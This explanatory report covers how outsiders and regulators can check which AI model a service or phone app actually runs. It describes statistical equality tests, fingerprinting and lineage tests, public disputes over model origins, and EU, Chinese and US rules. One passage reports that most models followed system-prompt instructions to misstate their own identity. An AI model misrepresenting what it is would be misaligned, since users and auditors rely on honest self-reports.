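A mismatch between two models can show that one isn't an unmodified copy of the other. In *Understanding Apple's On-Device and Server Foundation Models release* (2024), the security company Trail of Bits guessed that Apple's first on-device model derived from OpenELM, a model whose weights Apple had published, citing their similar size and training data. It concluded that the model was almost certainly not OpenELM itself, partly because the vocabularies had different sizes. That difference doesn't rule out a descendant of OpenELM, since a developer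 can replace a model's vocabulary and train it further.

### Model Equality Testing

An outsider can learn about the weights only by studying the model's answers. *AdaptPrint* (2026) defines a fingerprint as an identifiable signature that distinguishes one model from others. Unlike a watermark, a fingerprint usually comes from the model's natural behaviour.

Comparing single answers doesn't work, because models normally choose each token partly at random and the same model can answer the same question differently twice. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, therefore compare collections of answers. Their null hypothesis, the assumption that the test tries to reject, is that the suspect service and a trusted copy of the model give every possible answer with the same probability:

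$$H_0:\ P(y \mid x) = Q(y \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is an answer, $P$ is the trusted copy and $Q$ is the service. The test works as follows:

1. The tester chooses 20 to 25 prompts, such as the openings of Wikipedia articles.
2. The tester collects about 10 answers to each prompt from the trusted copy and 10 from the service, with the same settings.
3. For each pair of answers to the same prompt, a program counts the positions at which both have the same token.
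4. It combines the average counts into a distance, $m_{PP} + m_{QQ} - 2m_{PQ}$. These are the averages for two answers from the trusted copy, two from the service, and one from each.
5. It works out how large the distance would be by chance if the models were the same, for instance by shuffling the answers between the two collections many times. If the real distance is larger than 95% of the chance ones, the tester rejects the null hypothesis.

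Suppose two answers from the trusted copy agree at 12 of 50 positions on average, and so do two answers from the service. If an answer from the trusted copy and an answer from the service also agree at 12 on average, the distance is $12 + 12 - 2 \times 12 = 0$. If they agree at only 9, the distance is $12 + 12 - 2 \times 9 = 6$.

A test's power is the chance that it detects a difference that really exists. Gao and colleagues measured power by changing models themselves:

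| Change to the model | Power |
|---|---|
| Quantizing it, or watermarking its output | Median of 77.4%, but much lower for a 16-bit copy of a 32-bit model |
| Fine-tuning an 8-billion-weight Llama on 1,000 examples | Above 50% after one pass through the examples |
| Replacing it with a different model | 100%, except for some pairs of Llama models (about 75%) |

The fine-tuning result matters to anyone who wants to check more than the name of the base model. The researchers trained one copy only on computer code, but a test using only Wikipedia text still detected the change, because the training had also altered the model's behaviour on that text.

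They then tested 31 commercial services that offered four of Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, and 11 failed. A service failed only if its answers differed from those of both a 32-bit and a 16-bit copy, since a provider might reasonably serve the model at 16 bits per weight. Each audit cost less than a dollar. On the Wikipedia task, the answers from Perplexity's version of one small Llama differed from those of Meta's weights about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo's did.

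A failed test doesn't show that Perplexity swapped the model. The test measures how far apart two sets of answers are, and Perplexity could also have caused that difference by compressing the weights, changing how the software chose tokens or adding a watermark.

### When the provider tries to hide the change

The following year, Cai and colleagues, in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, asked how well such tests would work against a dishonest provider. They found equality testing much weaker than Gao and colleagues had. It detected quantized copies of smaller models less than 20% of the time. It did better on larger models, but no better than chance when only a fifth of the answers came from the quantized copy.

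Other methods were no better at detecting quantization. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise a model's writing style, but these were right only 49% to 52% of the time when distinguishing a model from its 8-bit copy, about the same as guessing. In earlier work, the same kind of classifier had told different models apart about 98% of the time, and larger from smaller models in one series about 80% of the time. Benchmark scores barely differed either. On MMLU, a 70-billion-weight Llama scored 78.17% and its 8-bit copy scored 77.84%.

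The simplest test is to ask the model what it is. The models tested generally named their family and developer, but stated their size or level of compression correctly less than 5% of the time. A provider can also use the system prompt to tell the model to call itself something else. Most models complied, though some occasionally contradicted the instruction.

Log-probabilities, which record the probability the model assigned to each token, gave the strongest results. They respond to small changes in the weights, so a tester can detect even quantization. However, only some services supply them, and the tester also needs a copy of the real model for comparison.

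Apple's on-device interface doesn't expose the system model's probabilities, according to Gubarenko's *iOS 26*, a record of a question-and-answer session on the 2025 system. In the forum thread *On Model Control & Metadata*, a developer later asked Apple about plans to add them. An Apple engineer pointed to a tool for benchmarking models that developers export themselves, which doesn't provide the system model's probabilities.

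### Allowing for honest differences

An honest provider may add a system prompt, discourage repeated words or change the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice of tokens is. These changes all alter the answers, so a strict equality test can wrongly flag the provider as dishonest. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses a broader null hypothesis that the answers came from the claimed model under at least one of 16 to 19 legitimate configurations.

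They look for individual answers that the claimed model would have been unlikely to write. Each answer gets a score:

$$z = \frac{\sum_t (s_t - H_t)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \sigma_t^2}}$$

The surprise $s_t$ is high when the claimed model gives a low probability to the token at position $t$. For tokens the model would produce there, the surprise has mean $H_t$ and variance $\sigma_t^2$. An answer with a $z$ of 3 is three standard deviations more surprising than expected from that model.

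Before counting such answers, the program finds the temperature that brings the whole batch's scores closest to zero. This removes most of the effect of a provider's settings, which shift all the answers together. A substitute model that writes one answer in ten produces a few outliers instead. The program flags the service if more answers score above 3 than the legitimate configurations would normally produce. In the main experiments, the limit was between 5 and 8 answers out of 200.

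Mei and colleagues tried this on 26 services that they judged honest, and the false alarm rate was at most 6.9% for each. They also simulated services that sent 10% of requests to another model. With 200 requests, power (the chance of detecting the substitution) was at least 69% in 13 of 16 cases. Equality testing and another older method had no power in the same setting after the researchers adjusted them to tolerate the same range of honest configurations.

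The test still had trouble detecting close relatives of the expected model. When the substitute was the previous release of the same model, the test's power ranged from 33% to 69% in three of the four cases. In the fourth, where the substitute's answers came from its developer's own platform, power was zero, even with 400 requests. The test also let services with 4-bit weights pass on short answers. Someone who considers a heavily quantized model a different model would want the test to detect those services.

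System prompts caused false alarms. One service openly added its own prompt, and the test flagged it in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with longer ones. A consumer app nearly always adds a prompt that users can't see, so a failed test could reflect the app's instructions rather than a different model.

### Services that sold one model as another

An equality test can reject the claimed model but can't identify the actual one. LLMmap, a fingerprinting method, tries to identify it. According to *Say Shibboleth* (2026), LLMmap sends an application eight probes, and a trained program identifies the model's version from the replies. In the study of shadow APIs by Zhang and colleagues, 11 of 24 endpoints failed this test.

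Some of the failures were large mismatches. Two of the three services sold a "GPT-5" that most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model. One service's GPT-4o-mini looked like Qwen2.5-7B. Two services seemed to answer requests for DeepSeek's reasoning model with its ordinary chat model.

Zhang and colleagues measured error rates on six endpoints they built themselves, three serving the claimed model and three serving a substitute. LLMmap wrongly reported a substitution 3% of the time and missed a real one 5% of the time. For equality testing, the rates were 4.67% and 18.67%. The test was easier for both methods than field use would be, because the researchers chose substitutes that LLMmap could already recognize.

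The GPT-4o-mini case could easily have been missed with the wrong benchmark. The real GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-7B scored about the same on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, with 44.61% and 42.93%. They differed more on AIME, a mathematics competition, where they scored 14.44% and 3.33%.

A service can also pass a fingerprint test and still perform badly. LLMmap identified the model as Gemini-2.5-flash on all three services, but these were the same endpoints that had done very badly on medical questions. Either the fingerprint was wrong or something other than the model's identity caused the poor answers, and a user who relied on the fingerprint alone would have missed the problem.

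Zhang and colleagues didn't ask the services for an explanation during the study, because a warning might have led them to change what they served. Their results are evidence of a mismatch, but they say the mismatch doesn't establish anyone's intent.

*One Token Is Enough* describes a test that needs even less text. The tester repeatedly requests a single token and records how often each token appears. Across 165 models, the test had an equal error rate of 7.3%, meaning that at one threshold, it wrongly rejected 7.3% of true claims and wrongly accepted 7.3% of false ones. With about a hundred requests, the rate stayed below 11%.

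### Tests of lineage

An equality test can't show whether Gemini Nano 4 derives from Gemma 4. Further training changes a model's answers, so even a model derived from Gemma 4 should fail the test.

With access to the weights, a tester can compare the numbers directly or look at what happens inside the models. *TokenPrint* (2026) takes the second approach:

1. The tester gives both models the same short texts.
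2. At four depths in each model, a program takes the intermediate result and passes it through the model's final step, as if the calculation had ended there.
3. It records the 20 tokens that each model would favour at that point.
4. It compares the two models' lists.

The lists contain pieces of text rather than token numbers, so the method can compare models with different tokenizers. It needs no random sampling and only one run of the model per text.

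A tester without the weights can examine only the model's answers, which gives worse results. *One Token Is Enough* assigned models to the right family 59.5% of the time, compared with 18.4% by chance. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) reports a significant gap between methods with and without internal access, and attributes it to the randomness of model outputs.

Distillation makes it harder to identify a model by its style. If Apple's on-device model wrote like Gemini, it could have been built from Gemini's weights or only trained on Gemini's answers, as Apple says it was. So even a perfect test of style would add little to what is known.

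### What the tests need

Most of these methods compare the suspect model with a copy that the tester trusts. Anyone can download such a copy of an open-weight model. Nobody outside Apple has a trusted copy of its system model, and the only samples an outsider can collect come from the devices under test.

| Test | Needed from the suspect model | Needed for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Token counts, as in Simon's study | The number of tokens in a text | A public tokenizer |
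| Gao and colleagues | About 10 answers to each of 20–25 prompts | The same from a trusted copy |
| Mei and colleagues | One answer to each of 200 prompts | The claimed model's weights |
| Log-probabilities | The probability of each token | The claimed model's weights |
| LLMmap | Answers to eight probes | Answers from known models, including the claimed one |
| *One Token Is Enough* | Many one-token answers | The same from a trusted copy |
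| *TokenPrint* | Results from inside the model | The same from the suspected parent |

Gao and colleagues suggest avoiding the problem by using the same service at an earlier date as the reference, so that the null hypothesis is that nothing has changed. On a phone, this would mean comparing answers from before and after an update. The comparison could reveal that the maker had replaced the model, but not what either model was.

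For an app that claims to bundle Llama, a reference copy exists for comparison, but it should run on similar hardware, because a phone and a data centre could give different answers from identical weights. *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a classifier that identified the software and type of processor behind a model from its prompts and answers alone. With the temperature at zero, the classifier made no mistakes in tests on four software engines and three kinds of hardware. Cai and colleagues saw the same effect when they switched off random sampling and compared commercial services with their own copies of the models. Over 100 questions, the outputs never matched exactly.

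Of these studies, only Simon's examined a model supplied with a consumer device. Dittmar and colleagues gave benchmarks and moral dilemmas to Apple's server model, and the developer with two iPhones compared the phones' tool calls, but neither used a test with a known error rate. Nobody appears to have published results from an equality test, LLMmap or a lineage test on a phone's system model.

### Llama 4 and Huawei's Pangu

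Public disputes about a model's identity have mostly involved models that run on servers or that anyone could download. In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick and advertised its second place on LMArena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers from unnamed models. Users noticed that the version on the site wrote longer, chattier answers than the one they could download. Meta's announcement had mentioned an "experimental chat version", but most readers missed it.

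Meta replied that it experiments with many custom variants, and denied separate accusations that it had trained on test questions. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the votes, said Meta should have made the customization clearer, and changed its rules. The downloadable version ranked around 32nd when LMArena tested it. Both the custom and downloadable versions were Llama 4 Maverick, and fine-tuning caused the difference in their rankings.

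In July 2025, an anonymous group called HonestAGI accused Huawei of building its Pangu Pro model on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. The group had measured how widely the weights varied in each layer's attention component, the part that relates the tokens in a text to one another. The pattern across layers had a correlation of 0.927 with Qwen's, where 1 is a perfect match. Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied building Pangu by further training another company's model and said it had followed the licences of the open-source code it used.

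Critics questioned whether the measure could distinguish copying from ordinary similarity between models. Both models' weights were public, but this did not settle the dispute because nobody had agreed beforehand how much similarity unrelated models show. The dispute seems to have ended without an independent examination of Huawei's training records.

### Solar Open and Composer 2

The outcome of a dispute in South Korea's government contest to develop a national AI model depended on this question. On 1 January 2026, the head of Sionic AI, a Korean company, claimed that Solar Open 100B, an entry by the company Upstage, was derived from the Chinese model GLM-4.5-Air. The evidence was a very high cosine similarity between some of the two models' normalization weights, which rescale numbers as they pass through a layer.

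Cosine similarity measures whether two lists of numbers point in the same direction, and its highest value is 1. Normalization weights are often positive and close to one another, which raises their cosine similarity whether or not the models share a history. For example, the lists (1.0, 1.1, 0.9) and (0.9, 1.0, 1.1) have a cosine similarity of 0.99, but their correlation, which first subtracts each list's average, is −0.5.

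Upstage denied the claim and held a public session the next day, where it showed its training logs and saved copies of the partly trained model. The accuser then apologized for not checking the claim more rigorously before making it, and Upstage advanced in the contest later that month. Upstage cleared itself with training records that no outsider could have obtained by observing the model.

The quickest of these disputes concerned Composer 2, which Cursor, the maker of a coding tool, released in March 2026 without naming the model it had started from. Within a day or so, a user found an identifier in the service's traffic that pointed to Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Cursor confirmed that Kimi was the base, but said it accounted for only about a quarter of the computing behind the finished model. One of Cursor's founders called the omission a mistake,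 and Moonshot said Cursor had used Kimi under an authorized commercial arrangement.

Unlike these four disputes, the argument over Apple and Gemini concerns a model on a consumer device. It also has the least outside evidence. HonestAGI and Sionic AI could compare published weights, and the Cursor user found an identifier. For Apple's model, outsiders have only the matching vocabulary.

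## What can regulators demand and check?

Upstage ended the argument over Solar Open by voluntarily showing its training logs, but officials can sometimes force a company to open its records. Depending on the law, they may be able to make the company state which model a product uses, obtain the supporting documents or weights, or test the product that people buy. Most of these laws are about safety, security or honest advertising, so they deal with a model's identity only incidentally.

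### The EU's documentation form

Since 2 August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required companies that release new general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of tasks, to keep technical documentation. They must give it to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, if it asks. Free, open-source models are exempt unless they pose a "systemic risk", according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

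A voluntary code gives makers one way to comply. Its transparency chapter, by Oliver and Bommasani (2025), *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter*, comes with a standard form. Several entries in the *Model Documentation Form* concern the model's identity:

| Entry | What the maker writes | Who can get it |
|---|---|---|
| Name | A unique identifier and the public versions it covers | AI Office, national authorities, companies that build on the model |
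| Authenticity | Evidence of origin, such as a hash if the maker distributes the files | AI Office and national authorities |
| Dependencies | Any general-purpose model that the maker modified or fine-tuned | AI Office, national authorities, companies that build on the model |
| Number of weights | The number to two significant figures | AI Office (the others get a range) |
| Source of the data | Includes any models that generated synthetic training data | AI Office and national authorities |

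The AI Office might therefore be able to get a hash of a system model, even though no maker appears to publish one. App developers and phone owners have no right to see it. The maker only has to supply the hash "where available", and the Act's own list of required documentation doesn't include one. Google signed the code in 2025. Apple wasn't on the first list of signatories, and a company that hasn't signed can comply in another way.

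The form could help with the dispute over Apple and Gemini. If Apple had fine-tuned a Gemini model that was already on the EU market, it would have to list that model under dependencies. It might not have to list a version that Google made only for Apple, because the entry covers models "previously placed on the market". Training on Gemini's outputs doesn't modify Gemini, so it wouldn't count as a dependency, but Apple would have to disclose this training to the AI Office when describing its synthetic data. The AI Office could get a written answer to a question that outsiders haven't settled, although the answer would come from Apple.

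### Beyond the maker's word

The AI Office must give a legal basis and a purpose for each request, and can ask only for the entries it strictly needs. If the documents don't show whether a maker has complied, the Commission can evaluate the model. It can request access through an API, which lets its software send prompts to the model, or through other technical means, including source code. The Act doesn't mention weights in this provision. An API would be a poor way to check a phone, because the server that answers could be running a different file from the one on the phone.

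Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine these makers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies to fines for refusing access.

Officials who supervise products in the EU can investigate more directly, by buying samples anonymously and reverse-engineering them, which Apple's licence stopped Simon from doing. The AI Office has the same power over an assistant if one company makes both the assistant and its model, as Apple and Google often do. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), this year's amendments expand the Office's enforcement role.

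However, officials can use the power only to enforce existing duties. The Act requires a chatbot's maker to ensure that people know they are dealing with AI, but not to tell them which model it is.

### When a fine-tune makes its developer responsible

A company that modifies somebody else's general-purpose model can count as the maker of a new model, which it must then document. In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission set the threshold at modifications that use more than one third of the computation used to train the original.

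A common estimate of the computation needed to train a model is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of weights, $D$ is the number of training tokens and $C$ is the number of arithmetic operations. A model with 3 billion weights and 10 trillion training tokens would need about $1.8 \times 10^{23}$ operations, so the line would be at $6 \times 10^{22}$. Fine-tuning it on 10 million tokens takes about $1.8 \times 10^{17}$, or roughly one part in 330,000 of that. Such a fine-tune could change an assistant's behaviour considerably without giving its developer any paperwork under these rules.

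Some AI models that run on phones may fall outside the rules. The Commission's rough test for a general-purpose model is whether its training took more than $10^{23}$ operations, and a model with 3 billion weights would need about 5.6 trillion training tokens to exceed that.

### Access to weights in high-risk systems

The AI Act is stricter about high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or decide who gets credit. Their makers must document each system's version and any pre-trained models they used or modified. Authorities can examine the documentation and training data, and demand source code if testing and documents prove insufficient.

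The Act explicitly lets notified bodies demand access to a trained model's parameters (its weights), but only after they have exhausted every other reasonable means of checking. Notified bodies are independent organisations that governments authorise to assess products before sale. Most high-risk systems don't need an outside assessment, and an ordinary phone assistant isn't high-risk.

These duties also do not apply yet. The amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. National Law Review reports that it delayed the date for stand-alone high-risk systems by 16 months. The dates for general-purpose models did not change.

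| Date | What begins to apply in the EU |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Documentation for new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Commission fines for makers of those models |
| 11 September 2026 | Reports of exploited security flaws, under the Cyber Resilience Act |
| 2 August 2027 | Documentation for general-purpose models released before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems |
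| 11 December 2027 | The rest of the Cyber Resilience Act's main duties |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI inside regulated products, such as machinery |

### The Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act covers phones, operating systems and apps. From December 2027, makers must draw up a bill of materials that lists at least a product's top-level software components. They don't have to publish it, but authorities can ask for it. Makers must also protect stored programs and data against changes that the user hasn't authorised.

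A weights file may not belong in the list, because the law defines software as computer code and weights are data. A maker might therefore list the runtime and leave out the model.

The integrity rule should cover weights, because it applies to data. If an intruder could replace Gemini Nano's weights on their way to a phone, Google might be in breach. But a company that securely delivered model B under the name of model A would satisfy the rule.

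### China's filing numbers

China comes closest to requiring an app to name its model. Its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), requires companies to file generative AI services that could influence public opinion before offering them to the public. An app that calls a model someone else has filed goes through a lighter procedure called registration.

In an April 2024 notice, the CAC told operators of generative AI apps and features to display the name and filing number of the model they use, either in a prominent place or on the product's details page. A local guide, 广州市工业和信息化局's *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, says only that companies "may" display the number. The CAC's wording should prevail, since it is the national regulator. A user can look up the number on a public list, but the list contains no hash to compare with a model file.

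Under the Guangzhou guide, companies describe their algorithm and training data, and submit blocked keywords and test questions. Those filing a model, rather than registering an app, also submit a safety assessment. The guide doesn't list model weights. China's interim rules on generative AI, 国家网信办's *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023), also require companies to explain their training data and algorithms during inspections and provide any necessary technical and data support. The rules don't mention weights, though an official might read "data support" as including them.

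Companies supply two kinds of test account, one with the content filters on and one with them off, so officials can separate the model's behaviour from the filters'. Provincial officials test the service for safety, and the national regulator then reviews it again. These tests take place before approval and through company-provided accounts, so passing them provides little evidence about which model file is on a phone a year later.

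### What China's on-device filings identify

In July 2026 the CAC published a list of seven on-device services for phones. According to Caixin's *China Clears Mobile AI Models, Paving Way for Apple Intelligence* (2026), this was the first time the regulator had cleared models made specifically for smartphones. The CAC added three more services in September, from Honor, Xiaomi and StepFun, as 魏 and 鲁 reported in *3款手机端侧生成式AI服务完成备案，荣耀、小米、阶跃在列* (2026).

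The July list includes some products that aren't models. *人工智能月刊* (2026), a digest from the law firm Merits & Tree (植德律师事务所), lists vivo's on-device model, BlueLM, alongside Apple Intelligence and Samsung Galaxy AI, which are collections of features. The filing by Apple's Shanghai company, dated 8 July, was for a service, according to *Apple Intelligence ofrecerá servicios de IA para móviles en China* (2026).

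More than one company's model may be behind that service. Alibaba told reporters that its Qwen model would be part of Apple Intelligence in China. *七款手机大模型获备案 多家公司回应* (陈, 张 and colleagues, 2026) cites unnamed sources who say Baidu is also developing an AI search feature for it. Similarly, the Merits & Tree digest reports that several Samsung flagship phones will carry MiniCPM, a model from the Chinese company ModelBest. An owner who looked up "Apple Intelligence" or "Samsung Galaxy AI" on the July list would find an approved service, but couldn't tell from its name which model wrote a particular answer.

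App stores do some of the checking. The labelling rules that took effect in September 2025, reproduced in 国家网信办's *9月起施行！网信办发布AI生成合成内容标识办法*, require a store to ask developers whether their app generates content with AI and, if it does, to check their materials on how the app labels that content. Huawei has gone further by adding a review of filings to its store, according to a CAC statement that Xinhua carried in July 2026. A reviewer can catch an app with no filing this way, but would also have to examine the model to catch an app that displays a genuine filing number and runs a different model.

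In the same statement, the CAC reported action against more than 14,000 websites, apps and other AI products since April. The campaign's targets included failure to file a model, but the CAC didn't say how many cases involved this or mention any product whose model differed from the one in its filing.

### False claims in the United States

The US has no national register of consumer AI models. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act when a company deceives its customers, whether or not the product contains AI. It can order companies to answer questions about their business, as it did in September 2025 with seven companies that offer companion chatbots. In an investigation, it can demand testimony and documents, including electronic files, so it could presumably demand a model's weights.

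Two of the FTC's cases were about how a company had trained a model. IntelliVision advertised its facial recognition software as trained on millions of faces. In December 2024, the FTC alleged that the company had used images of about 100,000 people and created variants of those images. Workado sold a tool for detecting AI-written text and claimed that it was 98% accurate. In 2025, the FTC alleged that independent tests had found the tool 53% accurate on general text, and that its model had been trained only to classify academic writing. Both companies settled.

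The FTC did not have to identify a set of model weights in either case. In the Workado case, testing accuracy was enough because the company had advertised an accuracy figure. A claim that an app "runs model A" is harder to test from outside, but the FTC has a legal advantage in challenging it because the agency presumes that explicit claims matter to buyers.

In July 2026, the FTC asked for comments on a draft policy statement about AI accuracy. According to the Merits & Tree digest, the FTC argues that a company may be deceiving customers if it advertises a system as objective while steering its answers for undisclosed reasons. The draft applies existing law and creates no new offence. It addresses hidden steering, but a company that hid which model it used would also be misrepresenting its product to customers.

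California requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data, and to update it after fine-tuning that materially changes the system. Another California law, due to take effect in August 2026, is more relevant to identifying a model because it requires large providers to embed hidden information, including the system's name and version number, in the images, video and audio their systems create. The law doesn't cover text, and the system's name may differ from the model's.

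California's safety law for the most powerful models is unlikely to cover a model that runs on a phone. Its threshold is $10^{26}$ training operations, and by the estimate above, a 20-billion-weight model would need more than 800 trillion training tokens to reach it. Illinois passed a law in July that requires yearly outside audits of large AI developers, but the audits are about risk, not which model an app runs.

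### Medical AI, where approval attaches to a version

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) controls changes to a model much more tightly when the software is a medical device. For example, the maker of a program that marks suspicious spots on chest X-rays describes the software to the FDA, including its version history, and gets permission to sell what it described. If the maker later retrains the model in a way that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, it normally has to apply again before releasing the new version.

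Since a change in the law in 2022, it can get some changes approved in advance through a predetermined change control plan:

1. The maker describes the changes it expects to make, such as retraining on images from more hospitals.
2. It sets out how it will retrain and test each new version, and what score the version must reach.
3. It assesses the risks of the changes.
4. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device. The maker can then release versions that follow the plan without applying again.

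The FDA can inspect the maker's records to see whether a release followed the plan. In its public guidance, the FDA doesn't ask makers to deposit their weights, so its control still depends on records and version numbers. Even so, unlike an iPhone developer, a hospital can find out which version it has and what the maker was allowed to change.

### An app that names the wrong model

Suppose a note-taking app's store page promises that it runs model A on the phone, and the app installs a fine-tune of model B.

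| Place | Who could act | Grounds | Evidence they could get |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | A national consumer authority | Misleading buyers about the product's main characteristics | The developer's proof of its claim, its documents, and a copy of the app to take apart |
| China | The CAC's local office, or the market regulator | Displaying the wrong model's name and number, or false advertising | Filing papers, the developer's explanations, and answers through test accounts |
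| US | The FTC or a state attorney general | A deceptive claim | Documents, testimony and outside tests |

In the EU, the AI Act would help little, because the app isn't high-risk and the fine-tune is probably too small to make its developer responsible for a new general-purpose model. Consumer law fits better. An authority can require the developer to prove a factual claim and, in cross-border cases, can buy the app and disassemble it. The authority would have to show that the false name was likely to affect people's decisions. If B summarized notes as well as A did, the developer would argue that the name didn't matter to users, but would then have to explain why it had advertised it.

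China has the most specific rule for this case, since the developer would be displaying the wrong filing number. The company behind model B may have obligations too, because China's separate algorithm filing system requires both the service provider and the supplier of the underlying technology to file (Han Kun, 2023). China's market regulator also published five cases of unfair competition in AI in February 2026.

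In any jurisdiction, build records would probably settle the case fastest. They would show which base model the developer downloaded, what it trained and which file it put in the app. Without them, an official could extract the file and compare its weights with model B's, if those are public. Finding that the file's hash differs from model A's would prove much less, since the file might be a quantized copy of A, which would also have a different hash.

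Officials need a reason to open an investigation, and a behavioural test by an outsider could supply one. System models are a harder case. If Apple or Google misnamed one whose base model was private, a regulator would depend on the company's records and its employees' testimony.

No regulator appears to have reported comparing the weights in a consumer product with a file or hash that the maker had submitted. The closest case comes from the South Korean contest that also involved the Solar Open dispute. In January 2026, the science ministry eliminated Naver Cloud because the image-processing part of its entry used weights from Alibaba's Qwen. Naver had acknowledged using them after outsiders pointed out the similarity. But the ministry was enforcing a contest rule about originality, and the models' weights were already public.

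### Trade secrets and frequent updates

Makers object that disclosure gives away trade secrets. Elon Musk's company xAI sued California on this ground in December 2025, over the law on training data summaries. The objection has some merit for a description of training data, which could help a competitor, but almost none for a hash, because nobody can reconstruct billions of weights from 32 bytes.

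Weights are the most sensitive item, because anyone who copied the file would have the product. The AI Act makes access to them a last resort and binds officials to confidentiality. A regulator could also test a model without taking a copy, as Schnabl and colleagues did in audits run inside a TEE. The regulator would still need evidence that the audited file was the one on people's phones.

Makers' other common objection is that models change too often for officials to keep up. This is a fair objection if a regulator wants to approve every version. For example, a long review of Apple's February 2026 guardrails would have left users with the older, worse filter in the meantime. The FDA's plans are one way around this problem, though they suit a device with a narrow purpose better than a general-purpose assistant.

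Recording each version would be much less work than approving it. A maker could add a hash to its documentation whenever it released a new file, and Google already does something similar for its Android apps.
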